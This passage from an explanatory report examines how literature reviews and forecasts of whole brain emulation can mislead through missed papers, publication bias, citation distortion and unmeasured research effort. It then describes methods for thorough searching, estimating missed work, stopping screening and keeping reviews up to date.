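A real advance usually leads to several papers, which gives a search more chances to find it. If three papers describe the advance and a search has an independent 40% chance of finding each, it misses all three only 22% of the time (0.6³), and the 37.5% probability falls to 18%. In practice, papers on the same advance tend to share vocabulary, journals and authors, so a search that misses one will often miss them all. Kaufman's search for "c elegans emulation" had this weakness.

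### Years of failure and years of work

Even a search with perfect recall can establish only that nobody has succeeded. How difficult this suggests the problem is depends on how hard people tried. In the earlier worm example, effort was all or nothing, but a field can also work for years at a fraction of its full effort.

For another illustration, compare two hypotheses about a problem. On the fast hypothesis, researchers succeed at a rate of 0.2 per year of full effort, an average wait of five years. On the slow one the rate is 0.02, an average wait of 50 years. If E is the number of full-effort years that researchers have put in, the chance that they have not yet succeeded is:

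e^(−rate × E)

Ten years at full effort and ten years at 5% effort, which amount to half a full-effort year, give very different results.

| | Chance of failure, fast hypothesis | Chance of failure, slow hypothesis | Odds in favour of slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort (E = 10) | 0.135 | 0.819 | About 6 to 1 |
| 5% effort (E = 0.5) | 0.905 | 0.990 | About 1.1 to 1 |

A forecaster who starts at even odds should end up 86% confident of the slow hypothesis in the first case and 52% in the second. At 5% effort, 200 years of failure would provide only as much evidence as ten years at full effort. A review that reports how long a field has been trying, but not how much work it has done, therefore omits the most important number. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate how many people work on emulation, but not how many full effort would require.

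Forecasters of artificial general intelligence face the same problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, describe a method by Tom Davidson that starts from Laplace's law of succession. In its simplest form, the law gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures:

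1 ÷ (n + 2)

If each calendar year counts as an attempt, the chance of success after ten years of failure is 1 in 12, or 8%, for the next year. If only years of full effort count, ten years at 5% effort make half an attempt, and the chance for the next full-effort year is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. Neither figure is a believable forecast for emulation, because the simple law gives even the first attempt a 50% chance. Davidson's variations let the forecaster start with a lower chance, but the result still depends on what counts as an attempt. In his AGI forecasts, this choice and the growth of research inputs can move the central estimate from the middle of the century to the 2030s.

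### Missing failures

Researchers have less reason to write up an experiment that didn't work, so a review based on published results will make methods look more reliable than they are. Research on strokes in animals suggests how large this bias can be. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2010) examined systematic reviews of treatments for strokes caused by a blocked blood vessel. The reviews covered 525 publications. According to EASE's *Publication bias in stroke studies* (2010), a summary for science editors, only ten of these publications reported no significant effect on the volume of dead brain tissue, and only six reported no significant finding at all.

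Sena and colleagues used a method called trim-and-fill to estimate what was missing. Small experiments give imprecise results, which should scatter evenly above and below the average. If many small experiments have impressive results and few have disappointing ones, the method assumes that other disappointing results went unpublished. It sets aside the unmatched results, recalculates the average, and then adds a mirror image of each unmatched result to stand in for a missing experiment.

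This gave 214 missing experiments on top of the 1,359 that the reviews had found, or 14% of the total. Adding them reduced the average benefit of treatment from 31.3% to 23.8%. Sena and colleagues say that publication bias might account for around a third of the reported benefit, but the reduction is about a quarter of the published average and about a third of the corrected one. Missing 14% of the experiments can have such a large effect because the missing ones are mostly discouraging. The correction is uncertain, since small experiments can exaggerate a benefit for other reasons, such as weaker precautions against bias.

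Such a correction can't be applied to emulation, because the field has no standard measure of success, but the same selection occurs there. Eon Systems announced its virtual fly in a video, while Dalrymple explained the failure of his worm project in forum comments.

Unreported failures also hide how much effort has been spent. Suppose a reviewer believes that researchers spent ten years at 5% effort, when unreported projects had brought it to 50%. In the illustration above, the failures favour the slow hypothesis by about 2.5 to 1, but the reviewer thinks they favour it by only 1.1 to 1. The forecast is again too optimistic, this time because the reviewer mistakes a hard problem for a neglected one.

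### Missing advances

Overlooking specialist or recent work has the opposite effect. The 2021 worm review, for example, missed the main advances in recording and reported no progress. When a forecast extrapolates a trend, a single missed paper can cause a surprisingly large error by changing both the starting point and the slope.

Suppose the record for some measurement was 1,000 neurons in 2010 and is 16,000 in 2026. That is four doublings in 16 years, or one every four years. At that rate, the record will reach about a million neurons after six more doublings, in 2050. A reviewer who misses the latest paper and believes the record is still 4,000 sees only two doublings, one every eight years. A million is then eight doublings away, and the forecast becomes 2090. Missing one paper would shift a trend fitted to many points less, but the published trends in brain mapping rest on only a few.

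Even specialists in medicine leave out much of the earlier work on their own question. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) used 227 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials, to check which earlier trials each trial report cited. It counted only trials more than a year older than the report, so that authors had some time to hear of them. Across 1,523 reports, the median report cited 21% of the earlier trials. The cited trials contained a median of 24% of the earlier participants, so the omitted trials were not just the small ones.

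Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited one. The median number cited was two, however many earlier trials there were. Two citations cover 40% of five earlier trials but 10% of twenty, so a forecaster who relies on one paper's reference list will miss a larger share of the earlier trials in busier fields.

These figures probably overstate how much the researchers didn't know. Robinson and Goodman could not find out why authors left earlier trials uncited, and some authors may have considered those trials when planning their own. Authors can also cover many trials at once by citing a systematic review. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* reports that, in a sample of 4,003 trials, the share citing an earlier systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–2008 to 71.8% from 2020 onward.

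That helps only if the reviews are complete, and reviewers also overlook one another's work. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent* describes a study of 52 meta-analyses in leading medical journals. Although 45 of them cited a recent meta-analysis on their topic, they cited only about two thirds of the previous reviews. Emulation is a much smaller field than medicine, so a specialist can know more of it, but its results are spread across disciplines that use different terms for the same work.

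### Where reviewers look and what they remember

Reviewers usually begin with the sources they already read. Sarma and colleagues note that most work on forecasting AGI appears in blogs, forums, forecasting platforms and independent reports rather than academic journals. They relied on their own knowledge of the field to find it, and state that their review is not systematic. The evidence on emulation is also split between journals and informal sources. A reviewer who searched only journals would find the recordings of the worm's brain but not Dalrymple's account of why his project ran out of money, and would probably overestimate the effort behind the failures. One who searched only LessWrong would find that account but miss the recordings, and would probably underestimate the progress. Both errors make the problem seem harder than it is. A reviewer who relied on company announcements would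 underestimate the difficulty.

Language causes a similar gap. Groups in China and Japan worked on several of the brain models described earlier. A reviewer who searches only in English will find what such groups publish in English and cannot tell how much else there is. If the missing papers report advances, the predicted date will be too late, and if they report failures, it will be too early.

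Reviewers can also leave out studies that they know well. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher who studies children's language problems recalls regularly citing three twin studies in talks, all of which found a strong genetic influence. A 2005 study got a very different result. The researcher had worked with its authors and knew the results, but failed to mention the study for a year or two and noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review. Such omissions push a forecast towards what the reviewer already believes. Reviewers will more easily remember the failed worm projects if they are convinced that emulation is centuries away, and the fly research if they are enthusiasts.

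### Citations that add no evidence

Authors who copy citations from one another can make a claim look much better supported than it is. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Steven Greenberg traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. According to the claim, patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. He collected all 242 English-language papers on the claim in the medical database PubMed and mapped which cited which.

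Greenberg examined the network for three kinds of distortion. He calls it bias when authors cite papers that support the claim and ignore those that weaken it, amplification when they spread the claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, and invention when they cite a paper for something it had not established. He concludes that these habits can give a claim authority that its evidence doesn't justify. He found the same distortions in research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, where applicants sometimes used them to argue for more money.

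Readers can also mistake one dataset for several independent results. The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, reports that four of the most authoritative papers in Greenberg's network came from one laboratory, and that two of those used the same data without citing each other. Suppose a result is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. A reader who starts at even odds should move to 9 to 1, or 90%, after two independent results, but only to 3 to 1, or 75%, after one result published twice. Double counting therefore exaggerates what the data suggest, whether they support the claim or count against it.

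The blog post itself distorts the claim by saying it concerns the muscles of Alzheimer's patients, when Greenberg was writing about people with a different disease. Anyone who cited the post instead of the paper would repeat the mistake.

A reviewer of emulation research can also count the same evidence more than once. Shiu and colleagues' fly model is the basis for their own paper, Eon's demonstration and much of Minnick and colleagues' simulation, so the three are not independent evidence that the model's simple neurons are good enough. The 2021 worm review repeated Kaufman's estimate of "hundreds of years" without a new calculation, and according to niconiconi, people later used the post as reading material at offline meetups.

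### The 2064 estimate

Sarma and colleagues also misattribute one of the best-known forecasts of emulation. In an appendix, they write that the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom gives about a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064.

But Sandberg and Bostrom give no probability for any of the roadmap's hardware dates. The date closest to 2064 is 2063, the supercomputer date for level 9, and most of their workshop participants expected emulation to need far less detail than level 9.

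Both the probability and the year match the 2014 model, in which Sandberg gives a 50% chance before 2064, "if it ever arrives". That paper is probably the source of the figure, but it isn't in the RAND review's references, and Sarma and colleagues may have relied on someone else who had quoted it. The figure can't come from the first versions of the model, which had a median of 2059. Robin Hanson quoted the 2059 date on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and kept the condition that emulation arrives at all.

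The wrong attribution makes the forecast look six years older than it is. It also credits a second author and suggests that an expert workshop backed the calculation, which Sandberg describes as largely his own guesses. The missing condition matters more, because the chance of emulation by 2064 is only 40% when the scenarios that never reach it are included.

A reader who finds 2064 in both the RAND review and Sandberg's paper might also think two estimates agree. Even the roadmap itself and Sandberg's model are not independent, since Sandberg took the model's computing requirements from the roadmap.

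Sarma and colleagues report that language models wrote most of their prose, and that the drafts contained wrong publication years, misattributed quotations, references to the wrong version of a paper and references to papers that didn't exist. Each co-author then checked every reference independently. The 2064 error survived, whether a person or a program introduced it. The cited report exists and deals with emulation, so a check of only those two facts would miss the error. Someone would have to look for the number in the report to catch it.

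Sarma and colleagues are confident that any remaining errors do not materially affect their conclusions. That is reasonable because their conclusions concern AGI and the emulation estimate takes up one sentence of an appendix, but the same confidence would be a serious error in a forecast of emulation.

### When a gap changes nothing

Some missed studies have no effect on a forecast, because they don't concern the last prerequisite to be met. In the invented run of Sandberg's model described earlier, scanning was ready in 2042, neuroscience in 2055 and hardware, which set the date, in 2058. If the reviewer had missed a paper that brings scanning forward to 2035, adding it would not change the date. A missed advance that made hardware available ten years sooner would bring emulation forward by only three years, to 2055, because neuroscience wouldn't be ready until then.

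Bad news about a prerequisite can push back the forecast date even if that prerequisite was not expected to be the last one met, whereas good news about it can't change the date. For example, a missed paper showing that the neuroscience will take ten years longer would move that prerequisite to 2065 and delay emulation by seven years, even though neuroscience had not been the obstacle. Reviewers therefore have a reason to look for unpublished failures even in areas that seem well ahead.

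In Sandberg's model, scanning is the last prerequisite to be met in only 8% of successful scenarios (17% with the older price data), so faster scanning alone would rarely bring emulation forward. Sandberg thinks better scans are likely to speed up neuroscience too, but did not include this effect in the model. If they do, these percentages understate the value of a missed scanning paper.

Omitting the two mapping projects that appeared while the 2025 State of Brain Emulation report was being edited probably does little harm to a forecast, at least for mammals. Recording lags so far behind mapping in large brains that two more maps would hardly change the forecast date. A convincing demonstration that researchers can work out a neuron's behaviour from its image would shift the forecast a great deal.

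## Finding the work a review has missed

Reviewers can find most of the work on a subject by combining several kinds of search, because papers missed by one kind often turn up in another. They can also estimate how many papers none of their searches found, although the estimate is usually too low. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from medicine and software engineering, so applying it to brain emulation takes some judgement.

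### The procedure

A thorough review usually proceeds like this:

1. The reviewers write down the question and the rules for including a study before they search, so that they can't adjust the rules later to suit a conclusion.
2. They search several databases and preprint servers, using synonyms for each important term.
3. They screen the results by title and abstract, then read the full text of whatever remains.
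4. They chase citations backwards, through the reference lists of the papers they have included, and forwards, through later papers that cite them.
5. They ask researchers in the field what is missing, including unpublished work.
6. They record where they searched, what each search produced, and why they excluded each study that came close to qualifying.

Bethel, Rogers and Abbott (2021), in *Use of a search summary table to improve systematic review search methods*, note that published reviews rarely give enough detail for anyone to evaluate the search. They propose a table that lists the databases and other methods used. A later reviewer can use this record to see where earlier reviewers haven't looked.

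### Choosing and testing the search terms

A database search finds only papers whose records contain the chosen words. Wohlin (2014), in *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies*, describes a review of software projects spread over several countries. The database search missed a relevant paper because the paper used the term "cross-continent" development. Adding broader terms catches more of these papers but also brings in more irrelevant ones to read.

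Reviewers can test their terms on papers they already know to be relevant. Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, call these papers a benchmark set and calculate:

relative recall = benchmark papers the search finds ÷ benchmark papers the database contains

If the database contains 20 of the benchmark papers and the search finds 14, the search's relative recall is 70%. The reviewer can probably find terms to add to the search in the six missed papers. The true recall is likely to be lower than 70%, because papers a reviewer already knows tend to be easier to find.

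Few reviewers report testing their search terms. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from 2022 in a range of disciplines and 100 plans for reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical treatments. Only one in each group mentioned such a test. Only 37 of the 100 systematic reviews gave all their final search terms, so readers could not fully repeat the searches in the others.

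Some papers are hard to find whatever search terms a reviewer uses. Ewald and colleagues (2022, *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*) looked at 265 references that searches had missed even though they were in the databases. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references that the searches found. The missed references were also more often from before 1991. Searching two or more databases improved recall, but every database has fewer words to match when a paper has no abstract.

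### Where one broad review found its sources

Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, traced the origin of all 495 sources in a review of how innovations spread through healthcare organisations. Six researchers worked on the review, which covered 13 research traditions. They found 30% of the sources through searches of 15 databases and 32 journals that they had planned at the start. They found 51% through citation chasing and 24% through personal knowledge or contacts. The shares add up to 105%, presumably because some sources were found in more than one way.

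The 24% combines papers the researchers already knew, papers colleagues recommended by email, and five they came across by chance, so it doesn't measure what outside experts contributed. One of the five was a major systematic review that somebody handed to a team member in a coffee queue.

Greenhalgh and Peacock also estimated how long some of the methods took.

| Method | Total time | Time per useful source |
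|---|---|---|
| Searching databases | About two weeks | 40 minutes |
| Looking through journals by hand | A month | 9 hours |
| Finding later papers that cite key papers | About a day | 15 minutes |

They couldn't time the search through reference lists, which was the most productive method, because they did it while reading the papers.

Database searches work much better for clinical trials, which have a standard design and a fairly standard vocabulary. Greenhalgh and Peacock cite earlier research on Cochrane reviews, in which searching 26 databases beyond the four standard ones added only 2.4% more trials. Emulation research has no standard design or vocabulary, and it draws on fields from microscopy to machine learning, so it is probably more like Greenhalgh and Peacock's healthcare review. But that was a single review, and they were auditing their own work. They also counted a source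 as useful if they chose to cite it, which doesn't show that leaving it out would have changed their conclusions.

### Citation chasing, round by round

Wohlin turned citation chasing into a fixed procedure, often called snowballing. Reviewers begin with a small set of relevant papers by different authors, from different years and publishers. They examine each paper's reference list and the later papers that cite it. If they can't judge a paper by its title, they check how the citing paper describes it before they fetch it. They read a paper in full before accepting it, because wrongly including it would lead them to more irrelevant references. They start the next round from the papers they accepted, and stop when a round finds no new ones.

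Wohlin tested the procedure by repeating a published review of methods for estimating the effort software projects require. Two teams had already carried out that review independently, using databases. Wohlin began with one Google Scholar search.

| Round | Candidates examined | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Initial search | 13 | 3 |
| 1 | 25 | 7 |
| 2 | 223 | 1 |
| 3 | 33 | 0 |

The search found 11 papers, nine of which both earlier teams had included. Wohlin examined 38 papers closely, compared with 24 and 38 for the two teams, so the effort was similar. Screening strictly by title could have missed five of the 11, because their titles did not clearly match the topic.

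This was an easy test. Wohlin had read the original review 6 to 12 months earlier and remembered roughly how many papers it contained. The 11 papers were also so closely linked that starting from any one would have led to all the others. Citation chasing fails when a subject has separate clusters of papers that don't cite each other, and Wohlin's three starting papers would have done little to prevent this because they had an author in common. If successive rounds keep producing many new papers, Wohlin recommends a fresh search with different terms, in case the starting set missed a whole cluster.

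Research on emulating the worm has at least two clusters, one of forum posts and one of journal articles. The posts link to journal articles, so a reviewer who starts with the posts can follow the links. But a reviewer is unlikely to find the posts through the articles, because biologists seldom cite forum posts and citation databases mostly don't cover them.

### What experts add

Reviewers have to ask people about work that nobody wrote up, because citation chasing can't find it. Wohlin advises contacting the researchers who wrote the included papers, especially the most active ones, once the rounds of citation chasing have ended, and starting the rounds again from anything they suggest. In a field with fewer than 500 dedicated researchers, a reviewer could write to a large share of them.

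Experts are most useful for explaining failures. Dalrymple's account of why his worm project ended, for example, reached the 2021 review only through his comments.

Experts are less reliable as a check that a review is complete. *Modular literature review*, which describes a method for reviewing health research, asked an international panel whether any articles were missing. Most members said no, and the review already included every study the panel suggested. The panel was nearly right, but 29 extra searches turned up four records that the review had probably missed and another four that were in the reference lists of papers it had already found.

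The people who know most about emulation also tend to have a stake in what a review concludes, as some contributors to the 2025 State of Brain Emulation report did. People who have left the field may find it easier to blame a lack of money than a flaw in their idea. Dalrymple blamed money and was partly right, but he also lacked some of the tools he needed.

Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking experts for things they can check, such as datasets, dates, budgets and unpublished results. They can treat an expert's opinion about when emulation will arrive as a forecast, separate from the evidence. They should also write to sceptics and to biologists who use the same methods for other purposes. Leaving experts out would not make a review neutral, because published work also favours success.

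There is little research on how well these search methods work. *A comparison of results of empirical studies of supplementary search techniques* covers methods that reviewers use alongside database searches, and finds that most of the advantages and disadvantages claimed for them have never been tested in practice.

### Estimating what is still missing

The overlap between two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how much work both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

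Suppose one search finds 40 relevant papers, another finds 30, and 20 papers are in both. The second search found 20 of the first search's 40 papers, or half. If it also found half of all the relevant papers, its 30 papers are half of the total:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different papers, so about ten are missing.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, recommend a small correction when the numbers are low. If M and n are the numbers of papers that the two searches found and m is the number they share, the estimated total N and its variance are:

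N = (M + 1)(n + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

variance = (M + 1)(n + 1)(M − m)(n − m) ÷ ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

In the example, N is 59.5 and the variance is about 26, so the standard deviation is about 5.1. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard deviations each way, from about 50 to 70, so between 0 and 20 papers could be missing.

Spoor and colleagues tried the method on reports of clinical trials in one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*. They compared a database search with a hand search and estimated that there were 160 articles in total, including two (range zero to six) that neither search had found.

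Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Bibliographic Search with Mark-and-Recapture*, tried mark-and-recapture outside medicine, on papers about methods for finding communities in networks. They compared two reviews from 2007, which listed 43 and 55 relevant papers and had 20 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 118 relevant papers, with a standard deviation of 14. A much longer review from 2010 listed 112 papers from the same period. The agreement is encouraging, but Fortunato wrote the 2010 review and co-wrote one of the 2007 reviews, so any papers he habitually overlooked would be missing from both.

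### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that the second search is equally likely to find a paper whether or not the first search found it. But some papers are easier to find in any search because they are famous, use the standard terms or appeared in a leading journal. Both searches tend to find these papers, so they overlap heavily and look more complete than they are.

For instance, suppose a subject has 100 relevant papers, 30 famous and 70 obscure, and each search finds 90% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each search finds 27 + 7 = 34 papers. On average they share 24.3 famous papers (30 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 0.7 obscure ones (70 × 0.1 × 0.1), a total of 25. The estimate is then:

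34 × 34 ÷ 25 ≈ 46

The two searches have found 43 different papers between them, so the reviewers would conclude that they had missed about three, when they have missed 57.

Loe and Jensen therefore treat the result as a lower bound. The correction for small numbers may lower it further. Spoor and colleagues take that correction from a 1951 paper. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* confirms mathematically that widely used estimates from 1951 are often too small.

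The estimate can also be too high. If one person searches only journals and another searches only forums, few results will overlap and the estimated total will be enormous, even if each person has found nearly everything in the sources they searched. Reviewers should make a separate estimate for each kind of source. The overlap also provides no evidence of papers that neither search could have found, for example because both used only English terms.

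With three or more searches, reviewers can use statistical models that allow for some of these links between searches, but the estimated number of missing articles then depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a gastroenterology review for which one model estimated 82 and another 127.

A forecaster can still use a rough estimate. If the searches in the first example found 50 of 60 papers, their combined recall is 83%. Someone who gave a 50% chance that a particular advance existed, and then learned that the searches had not found it, should lower that chance to about 14%. If the true total is 70, recall is 71% and the chance is about 22%. Since the estimated total is usually too low, the forecaster should lean towards the higher probability.

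### When to stop screening

A broad search can return thousands of records, of which only a few dozen are relevant. Reviewers can use software that ranks the unread records by how closely they resemble those already accepted, and updates the ranking as the reviewers decide on more records. The relevant papers then come up early, and the reviewers have to decide when to stop reading.

A common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row, such as 50. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes a rule with a statistical guarantee instead. Reviewers choose a target, such as finding 95% of the relevant records, and a confidence level, which was also 95% in the paper's tests. After screening the top-ranked records, they read the remaining ones in random order. They stop when this sample contains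 so few relevant records that there would be less than a 5% chance of finding so few if they were still short of the target.

If K relevant records remain among N unread ones, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is approximately:

(1 − n/N)ᴷ

In one of the test collections, only 47 of 5,999 records were relevant. When the software had brought up 45 of them, 5,029 records remained unread. The reviewers would have reached their target, but to know that, they would have to rule out that three or more relevant records were left. Even if they read a random sample of the unread records and found no relevant ones, they would need to read about 3,200 before the chance of missing all three, roughly (1 − n/5,029)³ for a sample of n records, fell below 5%. In a collection with more relevant records, they would have to rule out that 13 or more were left among 3,369 unread records,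 which would take a sample of only about 700.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated several rules 100 times on each of 21 collections from completed reviews.

| Rule | Runs that missed the 95% target | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row | 39% | 41% on average |
| Estimate the total from a random sample at the start | 40% | Most often none |
| Statistical test on a random sample | 3.3% | 15% on average |
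| Same test on the most recently ranked records | 1% | 17% on average |

The version in the last row did best, but its guarantee is weaker because ranked records are not a random sample. The guarantee depends on the records the software chooses being at least as likely to be relevant as those still unread. Both versions also repeat the test as screening goes on, which gives them extra chances to stop too early. Neither formally corrects for this, though it made little difference in the paper's simulations.

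In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) argue that any stopping rule should have a target and a level of confidence. They point out that stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row could leave recall as low as 53% in the worst 5% of runs. At the time, Cochrane's handbook did not recommend stopping early, and independent comparisons of the rules were lacking.

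The stopping rule's guarantee covers only the records that the search returned. If the search found 60% of the relevant literature, and the reviewers read 95% of that, overall recall is 57%. Better search terms would help such a review far more than a better stopping rule.

Two papers from June 2026 question whether recall is the right target. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the evidence is sufficient for the decision the review is meant to inform. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) also accounts for the effort of reading more and the consequences of deciding wrongly. Stopping this way suits forecasting because many missed papers would not change the forecast date, but it is risky when one unusual paper could change the date a great deal, such as a paper showing how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its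 image.

### A search plan for worm emulation

A reviewer could begin by asking what anyone has measured, built or attempted since 2011 that would help to predict the activity and behaviour of an individual worm. The review would include recordings of most of the worm's neurons, perturbation experiments, measurements of connection strength, models that researchers compared with living worms, and abandoned projects. It would exclude programs that use the worm's wiring for unrelated tasks, and studies of a few neurons unless they introduced a method that others could scale up.

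Few of the relevant researchers use the word "emulation", so the plan needs starting papers and terms from each field.

| Field | Starting papers | Search terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Connectomes of eight worms from birth to adulthood (2021) | "connectome", "synaptic wiring" |
| Recording | Prevedel and colleagues' calcium imaging (2014), NeuroPAL (2021) | "whole-brain imaging", "neuron identification" |
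| Perturbation | Randi and colleagues' atlas (2023), Haspel and colleagues' proposal (2023) | "optogenetics", "signal propagation", "functional connectivity" |
| Chemical signalling | Randi and colleagues' atlas, for its references | "neuropeptide", "extrasynaptic" |
| Brain and body models | OpenWorm's model (2018), the embodied model from Beijing (2024) | "whole-brain model", "digital twin", "connectome-constrained", "neuromechanical" |
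| Predicting activity | Simeon and colleagues' neural networks (2024) | "neural dynamics", "activity prediction" |
| Movement | Niebur and Erdös's locomotion model (1991) | "locomotion model", "biomechanics" |

The reviewer would combine each term with "C. elegans" or "Caenorhabditis", since "worm" alone would also return papers on parasites and earthworms. The papers from 2023 and 2024 are best for chasing citations backwards, and the older ones for chasing them forwards. The 1986 connectome is a poor starting point, because papers on every aspect of the worm's nervous system cite it.

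A reviewer should leave a few known papers out of the starting set, then check whether the search finds them. Suitable papers could include the 2019 connectomes of both C. elegans sexes, the 2020 adaptation of expansion microscopy to the worm, and the 2023 worm strain engineered for stimulating and recording neurons with light. If the search misses the microscopy paper, for example, the reviewer should add terms for imaging methods. Three papers are too few to estimate what share of the relevant work the search finds, but they can show that it is missing a field.

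Two people could then work separately, one searching databases and the other chasing citations, and compare their lists to estimate how much they both missed. Software may not save them much reading, because a reliable rule for when to stop reading saves the least when only a few dozen papers among thousands are relevant. Finding abandoned projects requires a separate search of forums, doctoral theses, grant records and project websites, followed by emails to the people involved. Chinese and Japanese databases also require a separate search, by someone who reads the languages.

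## Keeping a review up to date

Even a thorough review misses work that appears after its search, so forecasters who rely on it need to know how long its conclusions are likely to last and which new results should change them. Medical researchers have studied both questions, and their methods carry over to emulation with some changes.

### How quickly reviews age

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, followed 100 medical reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for the first sign that each needed updating. Some signs were numerical, meaning that a main result gained or lost statistical significance or the size of an effect changed by at least half. Others were a matter of judgement, such as new information about harm that would affect doctors' decisions.

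The median review lasted 5.5 years before such a sign appeared, and 57% of the reviews had one at some point. Many went out of date much sooner, partly because they were already old when they were published.

| First sign that an update was needed | Counted from publication | Counted from the end of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Already present at the start | 7% | – |
| Within one year | 15% | 4% |
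| Within two years | 23% | 11% |

The difference between the columns comes from the time it takes to write and publish a review. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* reports a median of eight months between the last search and publication in a sample of 300 reviews, and almost four years in the slowest case. A review's age is best counted from the date of its last search, but only 47% of the reviews gave that date in their abstract. Zanichelli and colleagues dated the preface of their emulation report September 2025 and released the final version in January 2026, when it was about four months old.

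Reviews age faster in busy fields. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that the median review in such a field stays current for just under three years. If reviews go out of date at a constant rate, with a median lifetime of m years, the share that is outdated after t years is:

1 − 0.5^(t ÷ m)

With a median of 5.5 years, the formula gives 22% after two years, close to the 23% that Shojania and colleagues observed. With a median of three years, it gives 37%. Three years is a reasonable working figure for emulation, but it comes from biomedical research and could be too high or too low.

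Individual numbers can go out of date sooner than the conclusions they support. The time needed to proofread a fly neuron halved about every 1.3 years between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a three-year-old figure would be about five times too high. A forecast extrapolated from it would be badly wrong, even if the conclusion that proofreading is the largest cost still held.

Updating every review constantly would still waste a lot of work. According to *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, only 3% to 9% of updates to Cochrane reviews change the results and conclusions. This is compatible with the 57% that Shojania and colleagues found, because they asked whether any important evidence appeared over a period of years. The lower figure counts individual updates, and many teams update on a schedule whether or not anything important has happened.

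### Deciding when to update

Cochrane first aimed to update its reviews whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and finally according to need. By 2016 it had published more than 6,000 reviews and could not keep them all current. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, set out a procedure for choosing, which they developed with a panel of review authors, editors, statisticians and other specialists. It has three steps:

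1. Decide whether the question still matters to anyone making a decision, and whether the review used sound methods.
2. Look for new studies, new methods, and new information about studies already in the review.
3. Judge whether any of this would change the review's findings or its credibility enough to justify the work.

A review can fail the first step because its findings have already settled the question. In 2001 a Cochrane review compared two rehydration solutions for children with diarrhoea. The World Health Organization recommended the better one and countries adopted it, so the question was no longer worth asking. A review also fails if its criteria for including studies are vague, and Garner and colleagues advise starting again with a new plan instead of revising the old review. The 2021 LessWrong post on worm emulation fails for this reason, because it had no inclusion criteria.

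At the second step, new methods can matter as much as new studies. One Cochrane review found no significant difference in malaria between people taking iron supplements and people taking a placebo, but it left open whether iron was safe or the evidence was too weak to show harm. An update that graded the certainty of the evidence could conclude, with high certainty, that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria.

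The third step includes credibility because readers will distrust a review that omits a famous study, even one that wouldn't change its conclusions. Garner and colleagues mention a deworming trial in two million children, which reviewers added even though it confirmed what the existing review had concluded. Someone also has to watch for new evidence after a question seems settled. Garner and colleagues describe a review of steroids in premature labour that seemed conclusive, but in 2015 a large trial found that promoting the treatment in poorer countries increased deaths among newborns.

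Two methods let reviewers check with little effort whether a review needs updating. In the Ottawa method, reviewers take the three largest and three most recent trials from the old review, use them to search for related studies, and check whether the new results would alter the size or significance of an effect. In the RAND method, they search five major journals and a regulator's website, then ask experts. Both methods miss some trials, and Garner and colleagues found little independent evidence about which tool works best. A reviewer of emulation research could adapt the Ottawa method by starting from the three largest and three most recent datasets for each species and following the papers that cite them.

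Applying the three steps to the 2025 emulation report suggests updating its fly chapter first. The report's question is still current and its methods are sound. Since its publication, Minnick and colleagues have compared a fly's real wiring with a rewired version in a simulated body, and Brunton and colleagues have shown that lifelike walking reveals little about a connectome. Neither result changes the report's main conclusion, that experimental data are the scarcest ingredient, but both would change the fly chapter's discussion of testing models. Zanichelli and colleagues write only that future editions "might" update the text, and give no date.

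### Running a living review

A living review has a fixed search schedule, and its authors revise the text when the evidence warrants it. Cochrane took part in a pilot of six living reviews, three of which were its own. The teams searched every one to three months, and some used machine learning and online volunteers to help screen records. Researchers interviewed 27 participants, some up to three times, and surveyed the teams monthly about their hours and the number of records they screened.

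Participants told Cochrane that a living review could save time in the long run, but only with a motivated team and a reliable routine. They worried about the continuous workload, the lack of long-term funding and an unsuitable publication process. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* describes a review of animal models of nerve pain for which a new search after three years found 11,000 new publications to screen. Monthly searches would have made this work easier to schedule, at about 300 publications a month, but would not have reduced the total.

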